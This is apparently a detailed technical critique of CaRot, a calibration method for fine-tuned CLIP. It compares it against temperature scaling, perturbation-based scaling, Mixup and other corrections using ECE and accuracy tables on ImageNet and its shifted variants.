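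FT, LP-FT and FLYP behave like model A. Scaling lowers their ECE on every shifted set, and their ECE after scaling is lowest on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, where their accuracy stays closest to its ImageNet level. On ImageNet-R, scaled FT has a lower ECE than unscaled zero-shot CLIP (0.0484 against 0.0541). On the other three sets, FT is only about 50% accurate, and its ECE after scaling is still between 0.14 and 0.18.

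CaRot behaves like model B. Scaling lowers its ECE on ImageNet and ImageNet-R but raises it on the other four sets. We would expect this if CaRot is underconfident on ImageNet and ImageNet-R, so that its fitted temperature is below 1. Lipsum-FT shows the same pattern more weakly. Scaling lowers CaRot's ECE on ImageNet from 0.0470 to 0.0401, so a user who checked only ImageNet would scale it and make its calibration worse under shift.

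The method of Cheng and colleagues, which also combines contrastive learning with self-distillation, gives the clearest evidence that a scale that suits ImageNet can be wrong for other data. According to *General Response*, temperature scaling barely changed the method's ECE on ImageNet (0.0532 to 0.0523), so its scale already suited ImageNet. Its OOD ECE was much higher, at 0.1558 before scaling and 0.1531 after.

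The improvement for LP-FT is uncertain because the two averages in the table probably come from different training runs. *General Response* lists an LP-FT model with 82.17% ImageNet accuracy, which matches the paper's second LP-FT run, not the one in its main table. This model's OOD ECE is 0.1935 before temperature scaling and 0.0979 after. If the paper's scaled value of 0.0979 comes from the same model, scaling halved the error instead of reducing it by a third. This run's unscaled OOD ECE was also only 0.025 lower than FT's, compared with 0.072 lower in the main table, which weakens the case for LP-FT itself.

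### Fitting the temperature on perturbed images

A temperature fitted on ImageNet is too low for model A on shifted images, because the model makes more mistakes on them than on ImageNet. To correct this, Tomani and colleagues (2021) perturb the held-out images before fitting the temperature, which lowers the model's accuracy and so usually raises the fitted temperature. The perturbed images keep their correct labels, and the method needs no images from the shifted domain.

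*General Response* compares this method with ordinary temperature scaling. The comparison uses the earlier version of CaRot, without the orthogonality penalty. The reply's unscaled row for FT repeats the scaled values, so the unscaled value below comes from the paper.

| Method | ECE, ImageNet, ordinary scaling | ECE, ImageNet, perturbed images | ECE, shifted, no scaling | ECE, shifted, ordinary scaling | ECE, shifted, perturbed images |
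|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.0561 | 0.1873 | 0.0736 | 0.0752 | 0.1444 |
| FT | 0.0463 | 0.0965 | 0.2186 | 0.1259 | 0.0822 |
| LP-FT | 0.0382 | 0.1434 | 0.1935 | 0.0979 | 0.1060 |
| FLYP | 0.0392 | 0.0539 | 0.1836 | 0.1217 | 0.0866 |
| CaRot, earlier version | 0.0397 | 0.0521 | 0.0917 | 0.0941 | 0.0763 |

These figures are the best evidence for the reviewer's objection. With a temperature fitted on perturbed images, FT is better calibrated under shift than the earlier CaRot without scaling, and only 0.003 worse than the published CaRot. However, FT's ECE on ImageNet is then twice as high as with ordinary scaling and slightly higher than with no scaling (0.0884). For FLYP, the same method lowers ECE both on shifted images and on ImageNet, where it falls from 0.0635 to 0.0539.

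The earlier CaRot still has the lowest OOD ECE in the comparison, at 0.0763. *General Response* argues that temperature scaling and CaRot can complement each other. This is true of the perturbed version of temperature scaling, but ordinary scaling made calibration slightly worse for the earlier CaRot and clearly worse for the published one.

Perturbation can also overcorrect. It doubled zero-shot CLIP's OOD ECE and more than tripled its ImageNet ECE. LP-FT also had higher ECE with perturbation than with ordinary temperature scaling, both OOD and on ImageNet. The fitted temperatures were probably so high that these models became underconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the method works only to the extent that the perturbations capture the shifts the model will meet. A user who doesn't know those shifts can't tell how strong the perturbations should be.

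### Mixup

Mixup changes the training data instead of the finished model. It blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion, so the target is rarely 100% for one class. Mixup Inference in Training (MIT) also trains on blended images but recovers separate outputs for the original images before computing the loss. *General Response* applies Mixup and MIT to FT and LP-FT because both methods were designed for cross-entropy.

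| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted, no scaling | ECE, shifted, ordinary scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 81.53% | 57.50% | 0.2186 | 0.1259 |
| FT with Mixup | 82.52% | 54.00% | 0.1806 | 0.1452 |
| FT with MIT | 81.64% | 52.41% | 0.2130 | 0.1084 |
| LP-FT | 82.17% | 58.22% | 0.1935 | 0.0979 |
| LP-FT with Mixup | 82.69% | 55.66% | 0.1426 | 0.1221 |
| LP-FT with MIT | 82.09% | 53.17% | 0.2176 | 0.1073 |

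Mixup raises accuracy on ImageNet but lowers it under shift by about three points. It also reduces overconfidence. Assuming FT is overconfident in every bin, Mixup lowers its mean confidence on shifted images from 79.4% to 72.1%, but the drop in accuracy offsets almost half of that benefit. After temperature scaling, both Mixup models are worse calibrated under shift than the same models without Mixup.

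MIT with temperature scaling gives FT a lower OOD ECE than scaling alone, but lowers accuracy by five points. A user choosing between these models by ECE would pick the less accurate one. Adaptive ECE ranks the fine-tuned models in the same order after scaling, so the choice of bins does not explain the ranking.

### The long-tailed ImageNet experiment

*General Response* answers the reviewer's objection by arguing that temperature scaling becomes less reliable when the held-out images differ strongly from those the model is later used on. To show this with a harder test, Oh and colleagues pruned the ImageNet training set to 116,000 images, with about 1,280 in the most common class and five in the rarest. They gave the validation set the same imbalance but left the test sets unchanged.

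| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted, no scaling | ECE, shifted, ordinary scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 68.56% | 52.32% | 0.2266 | 0.1214 |
| LP-FT | 69.92% | 49.51% | 0.1787 | 0.1131 |
| FLYP | 80.26% | 60.47% | 0.0929 | 0.1044 |
| CaRot, earlier version | 80.38% | 61.02% | 0.0877 | 0.0982 |

Temperature scaling harms the calibration of both FLYP and CaRot, which partly supports the argument that a model that is already well calibrated gains little from it and can become less calibrated.

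Temperature scaling still nearly halves FT's error when the training data is imbalanced. The result, 0.1214, is slightly better than the 0.1259 that FT reaches with balanced training data. Unscaled CaRot's error is 0.034 lower than scaled FT's, the same gap as with balanced data. This gap should have grown if imbalance had made temperature scaling unreliable, so the experiment doesn't show that temperature scaling fails where it is needed.

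The results also support FLYP more strongly than CaRot. FLYP uses no teacher, yet its OOD ECE is within 0.0052 of CaRot's and its accuracy is within about half a point. Most of CaRot's advantage over FT in this test therefore comes from the contrastive loss it shares with FLYP.

Under shift, FLYP is much better calibrated here than after training on all of ImageNet (ECE 0.1836), and a point more accurate. Shorter training may be the reason. If Oh and colleagues kept the batch size and the ten epochs, the model took about 2,300 steps instead of 25,000. Stopping FLYP early on the full dataset might then give much of the same benefit, with some loss of ImageNet accuracy. But the experiment also changed the class balance and can't separate that effect from the effect of shorter training.

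### A larger comparison of corrections

In a much larger test of whether calibrated training is worthwhile, Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, from recognising animals in camera-trap pictures to grading eye disease. Each task has a realistic shift, such as a new hospital, scanner or location. For the task closest to the ImageNet sets, they trained models on the photographs in DomainNet and tested them on clip art, paintings and sketches.

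They trained models with cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, label smoothing and entropy regularisation together, or focal loss. Entropy regularisation rewards predictions that spread probability over several classes, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently. They then applied these corrections to the finished models:

- TS is ordinary temperature scaling.
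- IRM uses isotonic regression to fit a curve that never falls from confidence to accuracy, and keeps the predicted class.
- IROVaTS combines isotonic regression for each class against all others with an ensemble version of temperature scaling. It can change the predicted class, and it tended to lower accuracy.
- EBS (energy-based calibration) gives every image its own temperature. It computes the energy $-\log\sum_c e^{L_c(x)}$ from the logits and compares it with the energies of correctly and incorrectly classified held-out images.
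- DAC (density-aware calibration) adjusts another method's temperature for each image, according to the distance between the image's features and their nearest neighbours.
- "+OOD" marks a correction fitted on held-out images plus some images unrelated to the task, in this case pictures of textures. EBS uses these images by default, and EBS- is the version without them.

TS+OOD makes a small change to temperature scaling. It fits the temperature on ordinary held-out images mixed with texture pictures, with about one texture picture for every ten ordinary images. Each texture picture has a label that gives all classes the same probability, so any confidence in a texture picture counts as an error. The temperature that minimises cross-entropy is therefore higher than it would be on the ordinary images alone.

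For example, suppose Model A's held-out set contains 100 photographs, plus ten texture pictures on which the model has a margin of 3. The best temperature rises from 2.01 to 2.22. Confidence on sketches then falls from 81.7% to 79.4%, closer to the accuracy of 70%. But confidence also falls from 88% to 85.8% on photographs, so the model is no longer calibrated on photographs.

Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets. Corrections that used texture images gave the lowest calibration errors under shift, even for medical images, but sometimes much higher errors on in-distribution data. EBS was no better than TS+OOD, so its advantage seems to come from the extra images rather than its more elaborate formula. DAC helped on some datasets, hurt on others and often changed little.

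Most of these findings also held for classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models such as CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. These classifiers were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whatever correction was used. Judging by a further test, the reason was pre-training rather than model size. Correction still helped these classifiers, and TS+OOD gave the best calibration averaged over ID and shifted data on six of the eight datasets.

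Roschewitz and colleagues found that no special training loss consistently beat cross-entropy after correction, and they conclude that calibrated training is unnecessary if one corrects the finished model. This seems to settle the dispute in the reviewer's favour, but the study compared ways of changing confidence during training with ways of changing it afterwards, and all the losses it tested led to similar accuracy. Correcting the finished model takes less compute and is enough for changing confidence. CaRot also raises accuracy, and the study did not include contrastive fine-tuning or self-distillation.

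Among fine-tuned foundation models with no correction applied, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the best calibration under shift on six of the eight datasets, though in-distribution calibration was often worse. CaRot has lower ECE than FT and FLYP both under shift and on ImageNet, the in-distribution dataset.

The advice changes for ensembles that average several models' predictions. Scaling each model before averaging gave lower errors under shift than scaling the average. This supports the order Kumar and colleagues used for zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP. Adding texture pictures often made ensembles worse under shift, perhaps because averaging already lowers confidence.

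### Temperatures that adapt to new images

A single temperature scales the logits of an easy photograph and a difficult sketch by the same factor. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* instead multiplies each image's logits by its own factor, derived from the original CLIP model. Because the factor is positive, the predicted class stays the same, and the method needs no labels from the shifted domain. It improved calibration for several ways of fine-tuning CLIP, including on unfamiliar classes and in new domains. Like CaRot's teacher, it uses the original model's good calibration, but only after training.

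*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) chooses a single temperature for a whole test set without labels, by matching the foundation model's predictions as closely as possible to those of a task-specific base model. The method is meant for foundation models whose raw similarities give almost uniform probabilities. The base model is somewhat overconfident under shift, so an overconfident fine-tuned CLIP would need a different reference.

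Calibration is also less sensitive to temperature in some models than in others. In Singha and colleagues' federated experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, zero-shot CLIP was best calibrated near a temperature of 0.5, and its ECE rose quickly at higher values. CLIP models fine-tuned with LoRA or the related method DoRA kept a low ECE over a wide range of temperatures.

### What scaling leaves unrepaired

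After ordinary temperature scaling, FT is still worse calibrated than CaRot, mostly because it is less accurate. Assuming FT is overconfident in every bin, scaling lowers its mean confidence on the shifted sets from 79.4% to 70.1%. CaRot's mean confidence is at most 70.5%, or about 68% if CaRot is underconfident on ImageNet-R. The two models are therefore about equally confident, but CaRot classifies 62.55% of the images correctly and FT 57.50%.

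A higher temperature could lower FT's confidence further and bring it closer to its accuracy, as fitting on perturbed images does, but it could not correct any of FT's wrong answers. It would also be of little help to a hospital that sends its least certain scans to a physician. With two classes, applying the same temperature to every scan never changes how the scans rank by confidence, so a hospital that sends a fixed share would send the same scans. With more classes, the ranking can change somewhat.

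Calibrated training can change accuracy and how images rank by confidence, as well as overall confidence. These changes are not always improvements. Mixup, for example, reduced accuracy under shift. Calibrated training also takes more compute than correcting the model afterwards, and it has to happen before anyone knows which images the model will be used on.

Averaging FLYP's weights with those of zero-shot CLIP takes less training time than CaRot and gives slightly higher accuracy under shift (63.42%), but its ECE is 0.1530, compared with 0.0791 for CaRot. If a temperature fitted on perturbed images reduced that error by the same proportion as it did for FLYP alone, the ECE would fall to about 0.072. Oh and colleagues tested weight averaging and temperature scaling only separately, so it is unclear whether CaRot is worth its extra training time.

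## Whether the bound's two terms predict calibration in practice

Experiments can test the practical advice that Oh and colleagues draw from the bound behind CaRot, though they cannot contradict the bound itself. If the advice is right, models with a lower ID ECE and a larger $\sigma_{\min}$ (the smallest singular value) should have a lower OOD ECE, and improving either quantity should improve calibration under shift.

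Oh and colleagues tested the bound's two terms on synthetic data and then on CLIP. The synthetic results fit the advice drawn from the bound. In CLIP, a larger $\sigma_{\min}$ made almost no difference to OOD ECE, and ID ECE predicted OOD ECE well only among models that all seem to be overconfident on ImageNet.

### The synthetic experiment

Oh and colleagues generated data with 1,000 Gaussian features and a binary label, and flipped 15% of the labels at random. In the ID data, the first 800 features carry information about the label and the last 200 are noise. To make OOD data, they shifted the means of the first 400 features, which removed their connection to the label, and scaled the next 400 down by half.

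They then trained 111 three-layer networks with four objectives and various penalty strengths. The first objective had no penalty, the second added an orthogonality constraint on the last weight matrix, and the third added self-distillation, in which a finished network teaches a new one of the same kind. The fourth used both penalties. The table shows the best results for each objective, averaged over three runs.

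| Objective | $\sigma_{\min}$, ID | ECE, ID | Squared error, OOD | ECE, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.09 | 0.1666 | 0.2581 | 0.2477 |
| Orthogonality constraint | 4.96 | 0.1528 | 0.1932 | 0.1781 |
| Self-distillation | 3.14 | 0.1308 | 0.2170 | 0.1720 |
| Both | 6.60 | 0.1391 | 0.1877 | 0.1596 |

Together, the two penalties reduce OOD ECE by more than a third. Oh and colleagues combined the two terms into one number for each of the 111 networks and found that this number correlated strongly with both OOD errors. They concluded that the theorem "empirically holds".

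Oh and colleagues computed the combined number by standardising $1/\sigma_{\min}$ and ID ECE across the 111 networks and averaging them. This gives both terms equal weight, whereas the theorem multiplies $1/\sigma_{\min}$ by the number of features. Even with a single feature, that term would fall by 0.33 from the first row of the table to the last, while the four ID ECEs differ by at most 0.036. The theorem's sum would therefore rank the four objectives by $\sigma_{\min}$ alone, putting the orthogonality constraint ahead of self-distillation. The measured OOD ECEs put these two in the opposite order, although they differ by only 0.006. An equal-weight average of the four rows does put all four OOD ECEs in the right order, so the experiment supports averaging the two terms, a rule of thumb inspired by the theorem, more than it supports the theorem itself.

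A strong correlation with the average also doesn't show that both terms matter. Suppose ID ECE alone determined OOD ECE, with a correlation of 1, and $1/\sigma_{\min}$ had a correlation of 0.8 with ID ECE. The average of the two would still have a correlation of 0.95 with OOD ECE. This scenario is realistic because each penalty improved both terms. The orthogonality constraint lowered ID ECE and raised $\sigma_{\min}$, and self-distillation also raised $\sigma_{\min}$ by half.

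The flipped labels may be a common cause of both errors. No model can match more than about 85% of the test labels, and a network that memorises flipped training labels becomes too confident on both ID and OOD data. Any penalty that restrains confidence would then lower both errors. The orthogonality constraint may be such a penalty, because if the last weight matrix is the output layer, the constraint keeps its columns at length one, which directly limits the logits.

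The experiment also violates the theorem's requirement that the marginals match, since the shift changes 800 of the 1,000 input features. The reported values of $\sigma_{\min}$ are too large for the theorem's matrix, probably by a constant factor. Such a factor wouldn't affect the correlations, but the values can't be inserted into the bound.

### Raising the smallest singular value in CLIP

Oh and colleagues added the orthogonality constraint and self-distillation, separately and together, to both standard cross-entropy fine-tuning and contrastive fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16.

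| Loss | Added | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Nothing | 81.53% | 0.0884 | 57.50% | 0.2186 |
| Cross-entropy | Constraint | 81.45% | 0.0874 | 59.10% | 0.2051 |
| Cross-entropy | Self-distillation | 82.18% | 0.0601 | 60.73% | 0.1698 |
| Cross-entropy | Both | 82.20% | 0.0634 | 60.11% | 0.1762 |
| Contrastive | Nothing | 82.69% | 0.0635 | 59.40% | 0.1836 |
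| Contrastive | Constraint | 82.51% | 0.0651 | 59.51% | 0.1803 |
| Contrastive | Self-distillation | 83.03% | 0.0523 | 62.28% | 0.0772 |
| Contrastive | Both (CaRot) | 83.13% | 0.0470 | 62.55% | 0.0791 |

Self-distillation accounts for nearly all of CaRot's gain in calibration. It lowers OOD ECE by 0.1064 when added to the contrastive loss, while the constraint lowers it by only 0.0033. Adding the constraint to a model that already has self-distillation raises OOD ECE by 0.0019. With cross-entropy, the constraint also improves calibration on its own but slightly worsens it when combined with self-distillation.

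The constraint has its largest effect in standard fine-tuning, where it lowers OOD ECE by 0.0135. This reduction seems to come entirely from higher accuracy. Accuracy on the shifted sets rises by 1.6 points, while mean confidence, if the models are overconfident in every bin, goes only from 79.4% to 79.6%. When self-distillation is also used, the constraint lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, and mean confidence, under the same assumption, stays at 77.7%.

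Oh and colleagues plotted the 20 smallest singular values of the image features for models fine-tuned with the contrastive loss, with and without the constraint. The constraint raised these values, as intended, but calibration under shift hardly changed, with OOD ECEs of 0.1836 and 0.1803 for the two models.

A stronger constraint doesn't help either. The next table shows Oh and colleagues' results from varying the constraint's weight while keeping self-distillation at full strength.

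| Constraint weight | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0523 | 62.28% | 0.0772 |
| 0.1 | 0.0511 | 62.42% | 0.0779 |
| 0.2 (CaRot) | 0.0470 | 62.55% | 0.0791 |
| 0.5 | 0.0478 | 62.44% | 0.0798 |
| 1.0 | 0.0499 | 62.49% | 0.0781 |

The OOD ECEs differ by at most 0.0026, and the model without the constraint has the lowest. Differences this small could be chance, given how much ECE varied in Nam and colleagues' repeated measurements. The constraint may still be worth keeping because it reduced ECE on ImageNet by 0.005, but the theory predicted a greater benefit.

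The variant that rewards a large $\sigma_{\min}$ directly is a cleaner test because it doesn't rely on the projection matrix to change the features. Adding this reward to the contrastive loss with self-distillation lowered OOD ECE from 0.0772 to 0.0770 and raised OOD accuracy by 0.12 points. Oh and colleagues describe both singular-value penalties as remarkably better than FLYP, whose OOD ECE is 0.1836, but CaRot's version of the loss also includes self-distillation, which FLYP lacks, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

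A weak relationship is unsurprising, because recombining the features, as in the earlier example with $u$ and $v$, can raise $\sigma_{\min}$ without changing any prediction. Training that raises $\sigma_{\min}$ can improve calibration only if it also changes the model's predictions in a useful way.

The choice of self-distillation weight in CaRot is some evidence that $\sigma_{\min}$ helps predict OOD calibration. Oh and colleagues used $\sigma_{\min}$ to choose the weight and settled on 1.5. Using ID ECE, they would have chosen 1.0, where OOD ECE is 0.0997, higher than Lipsum-FT's 0.0914, so CaRot's lead over Lipsum-FT depends on this choice. If $\sigma_{\min}$ was largest at 1.5, it was the better predictor of the two, but the paper doesn't list its values for the different weights, so we can't tell how much larger it was at 1.5.

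### Ranking models by their ImageNet calibration

A rank correlation is 1 if two measures rank a group of models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The values below are rank correlations between ID ECE and OOD ECE, calculated from the results of Oh and colleagues.

| Group of models | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot and fine-tuned | 6 | 0.6 |
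| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned only | 5 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50, zero-shot and fine-tuned | 5 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned only | 4 | 1.0 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot and fine-tuned | 5 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/14, fine-tuned only | 4 | 1.0 |
| ViT-B/16, all combinations of loss and penalty | 8 | 0.95 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned, after temperature scaling | 5 | 0.3 |
| ViT-B/16, five weights of self-distillation | 5 | 0.3 |
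| ViT-B/16, five weights of the constraint | 5 | −0.9 |

The groups are small and overlap, and the last value comes from OOD differences that may be noise. Still, ID ECE predicts OOD ECE well when the models come from different fine-tuning methods. On all three backbones, the fine-tuned model with the highest ID ECE also has the highest OOD ECE. Including zero-shot CLIP lowers the correlation each time because its OOD ECE is much lower than expected from its ID ECE.

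Ranking models by calibration error is easier than predicting how large the error will be. LP-FT, for instance, has a lower ID ECE than zero-shot CLIP but twice its OOD ECE. After temperature scaling on ImageNet, the ID ECEs of LP-FT, FLYP, Lipsum-FT and CaRot lie within 0.0021 of each other, but their OOD ECEs range from 0.0931 to 0.1217. ID ECE is then almost no help in predicting OOD ECE.

The effect of self-distillation is also hard to explain by ID calibration. Adding it to cross-entropy lowers ID ECE, measured on ImageNet, by 0.0283 and OOD ECE by 0.0488. Adding it to the contrastive loss lowers ID ECE less, by 0.0112, but OOD ECE more, by 0.1064.

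The self-distillation weight gives the clearest counterexample. Raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 worsens ID ECE from 0.0388 to 0.0634 but improves OOD ECE from 0.0997 to 0.0781. At a weight of zero, ID ECE is 0.0651, almost the same as at 2.0, but OOD ECE is 0.1803. Oh and colleagues interpret these results as an inevitable trade-off between adapting to ImageNet and generalising beyond it. This trade-off describes the pattern but doesn't explain why two models with nearly the same ID ECE differ so much under shift.

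### Underconfidence on ImageNet

ECE doesn't measure the direction of a calibration error. A model that is overconfident by 5 points in every bin has the same ECE as one that is underconfident by 5 points, but a shift affects their calibration differently. Suppose both models classify 80% of ImageNet photographs and 60% of sketches correctly, and each model's average confidence falls by 10 points from photographs to sketches. On sketches, the first model is then overconfident by 15 points on average, and the second by 5.

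| Model | Confidence, photographs | Gap, photographs | Confidence, sketches | Gap, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident on photographs | 85% | +5 points | 75% | +15 points |
| Underconfident on photographs | 75% | −5 points | 65% | +5 points |

The second model is three times better calibrated on sketches because its initial caution offsets half of the gap that the shift opens up.

Self-distillation probably has this effect on CLIP. A heavier weight brings the student's target closer to the teacher's softer probabilities and slows the teacher's rise in confidence. If the correct caption again starts at a probability of 60%, the earlier rough calculation for the moving teacher gives final targets of about 98%, 95%, 92% and 88% at weights of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Confidence should therefore fall steadily as the weight rises and eventually drop below accuracy on ImageNet.

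If this is right, ECE on each test set should first fall as overconfidence disappears and then rise as underconfidence replaces it. Test sets with little overconfidence at the start should reach their minimum ECE first. The measured ECEs follow this pattern on all six test sets, which are listed here in order of their ECE without self-distillation.

| Test set | Weight 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 (CaRot) | 2.0 | Lowest at |
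|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0651 | 0.0482 | 0.0388 | 0.0470 | 0.0634 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.0910 | 0.0599 | 0.0405 | 0.0575 | 0.0785 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.1104 | 0.0791 | 0.0544 | 0.0367 | 0.0467 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.2132 | 0.1533 | 0.0914 | 0.0699 | 0.0796 | 1.5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.2411 | 0.1960 | 0.1481 | 0.1075 | 0.0829 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.2459 | 0.2002 | 0.1640 | 0.1240 | 0.1030 | 2.0 |

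The paper's detailed results for a weight of 1.5 come from the model without the orthogonality constraint, so some of the other runs may lack it too. The minima are in the same places with either version.

The ImageNet-R results show why the later rise in ECE is more likely due to falling confidence. When the weight increases from 1.0 to 2.0, accuracy rises from 76.4% to 78.3% while ECE nearly doubles. If the model were overconfident in every bin at both weights, its mean confidence would have risen from 80% to 86%, even though the loss should lower it. If the model is instead underconfident at the higher weight, its mean confidence there is about 70%.

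CaRot's ECE is lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet (0.0367 against 0.0470), even though it is nine points less accurate there. No other fine-tuned model shows this pattern. If CaRot were overconfident throughout on ImageNet, its mean confidence there would be 87.8%, and it would have to fall by at least ten points on ImageNet-V2. On the same assumption, the confidence of FT, LP-FT and FLYP falls by only four to six points. If CaRot is instead underconfident on ImageNet, with a mean confidence of 78.4%, a fall of about five points would bring it within a point of its accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Ordinary temperature scaling harmed CaRot's calibration under shift, which also suggests that CaRot is underconfident on ImageNet.

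The self-distillation results are also no longer puzzling if underconfidence counts as a negative gap, because the larger change in the ImageNet gap then goes with the larger fall in OOD ECE. With the contrastive loss, the gap would move from +0.0635 to −0.0523, a change of 0.116, and OOD ECE falls by 0.106. With cross-entropy, where the model seems to stay overconfident, the gap falls by 0.028 and OOD ECE by 0.049.

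Oh and colleagues measure how much calibration a model loses under shift by subtracting its ID ECE from its OOD ECE. The difference is 0.0321 for CaRot and 0.1201 for FLYP, which suggests that the shift barely affects CaRot's calibration. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy gives a different result. If CaRot is underconfident on ImageNet and ImageNet-R and overconfident on the three hardest sets, its mean confidence drops 9 to 10 points less than its accuracy does, compared with 12 for FLYP and 13 for FT. CaRot's confidence would then adjust to the shift somewhat better than the others', but most of its advantage would come from starting at a lower level of confidence.

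This is an inference from accuracies and calibration errors, and it assumes that all bins in a test set err in the same direction. If some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, the gaps are smaller than these figures. The direct check is a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence in each bin and shows underconfidence as accuracy above the diagonal. Oh and colleagues include such diagrams in their appendix but don't mention underconfidence when they explain the results.

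Underconfidence may also explain why label smoothing matched self-distillation's ID ECE but had a much higher OOD ECE. The label-smoothed model is probably still overconfident on ImageNet, since its ECE rises to 0.0726 on ImageNet-V2, whereas CaRot's falls. It would then be overconfident on ImageNet by almost as much as CaRot is underconfident. Comparing models with equal mean confidence on ImageNet would show how much self-distillation's image-specific targets help.

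Underconfidence on ImageNet can improve calibration under shift, but only for shifts of a certain size. CaRot is only 5.4 points less accurate on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and its ECE on ImageNet-R is higher than at a weight of 1.0. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy is 31.5 points lower than on ImageNet, and it presumably remains overconfident. Fitting FT's temperature on perturbed images involves the same tradeoff, but FT's ID ECE is then about twice CaRot's. CaRot needs less underconfidence on ImageNet than FT because it is more accurate under shift.

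For a user with only ImageNet images, the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy should predict OOD calibration better than ID ECE does. In the experiment with five distillation weights, the gap would rank the OOD ECEs perfectly if the model is overconfident at the two lowest weights and underconfident at the two highest. It can't show how underconfident the model needs to be on ImageNet, since that depends on how much accuracy will drop on the new images.

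### Evidence from other models

Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt results test the ID term separately, because temperature scaling changed the model's calibration but not its features. Scaling improved calibration on ImageNet but worsened it on ImageNet-A, so ID calibration error alone does not control OOD calibration error.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that predict a model's performance on shifted data, also found that good calibration on ImageNet need not carry over to other datasets. An ensemble's class-wise calibration error was much larger on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and larger still on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells.

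The purpose of *ODP-Bench* was to check a condition in the theory behind Agreement, a method that estimates accuracy from how often models give the same answer. The condition is that the ensemble of models is calibrated. Agreement's predictions had a higher rank correlation with actual performance on RxRx1 (0.979) than on ImageNet-R (0.926), even though calibration was worse on RxRx1. *ODP-Bench* concludes that the method doesn't necessarily depend on calibration to work. CaRot may be similar, since its self-distillation improves OOD calibration even where ID calibration error, which it was meant to reduce, increases.

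There is less evidence on the singular-value term. TRACER is slightly better calibrated under shift than CaRot without the orthogonality penalty, but it differs from CaRot in other ways too, and its results don't include $\sigma_{\min}$. A better test would be to fine-tune CLIP with several strengths of the direct penalty, report the $\sigma_{\min}$ that each run reaches, and compare OOD ECE among runs with the same accuracy and mean confidence on ImageNet.
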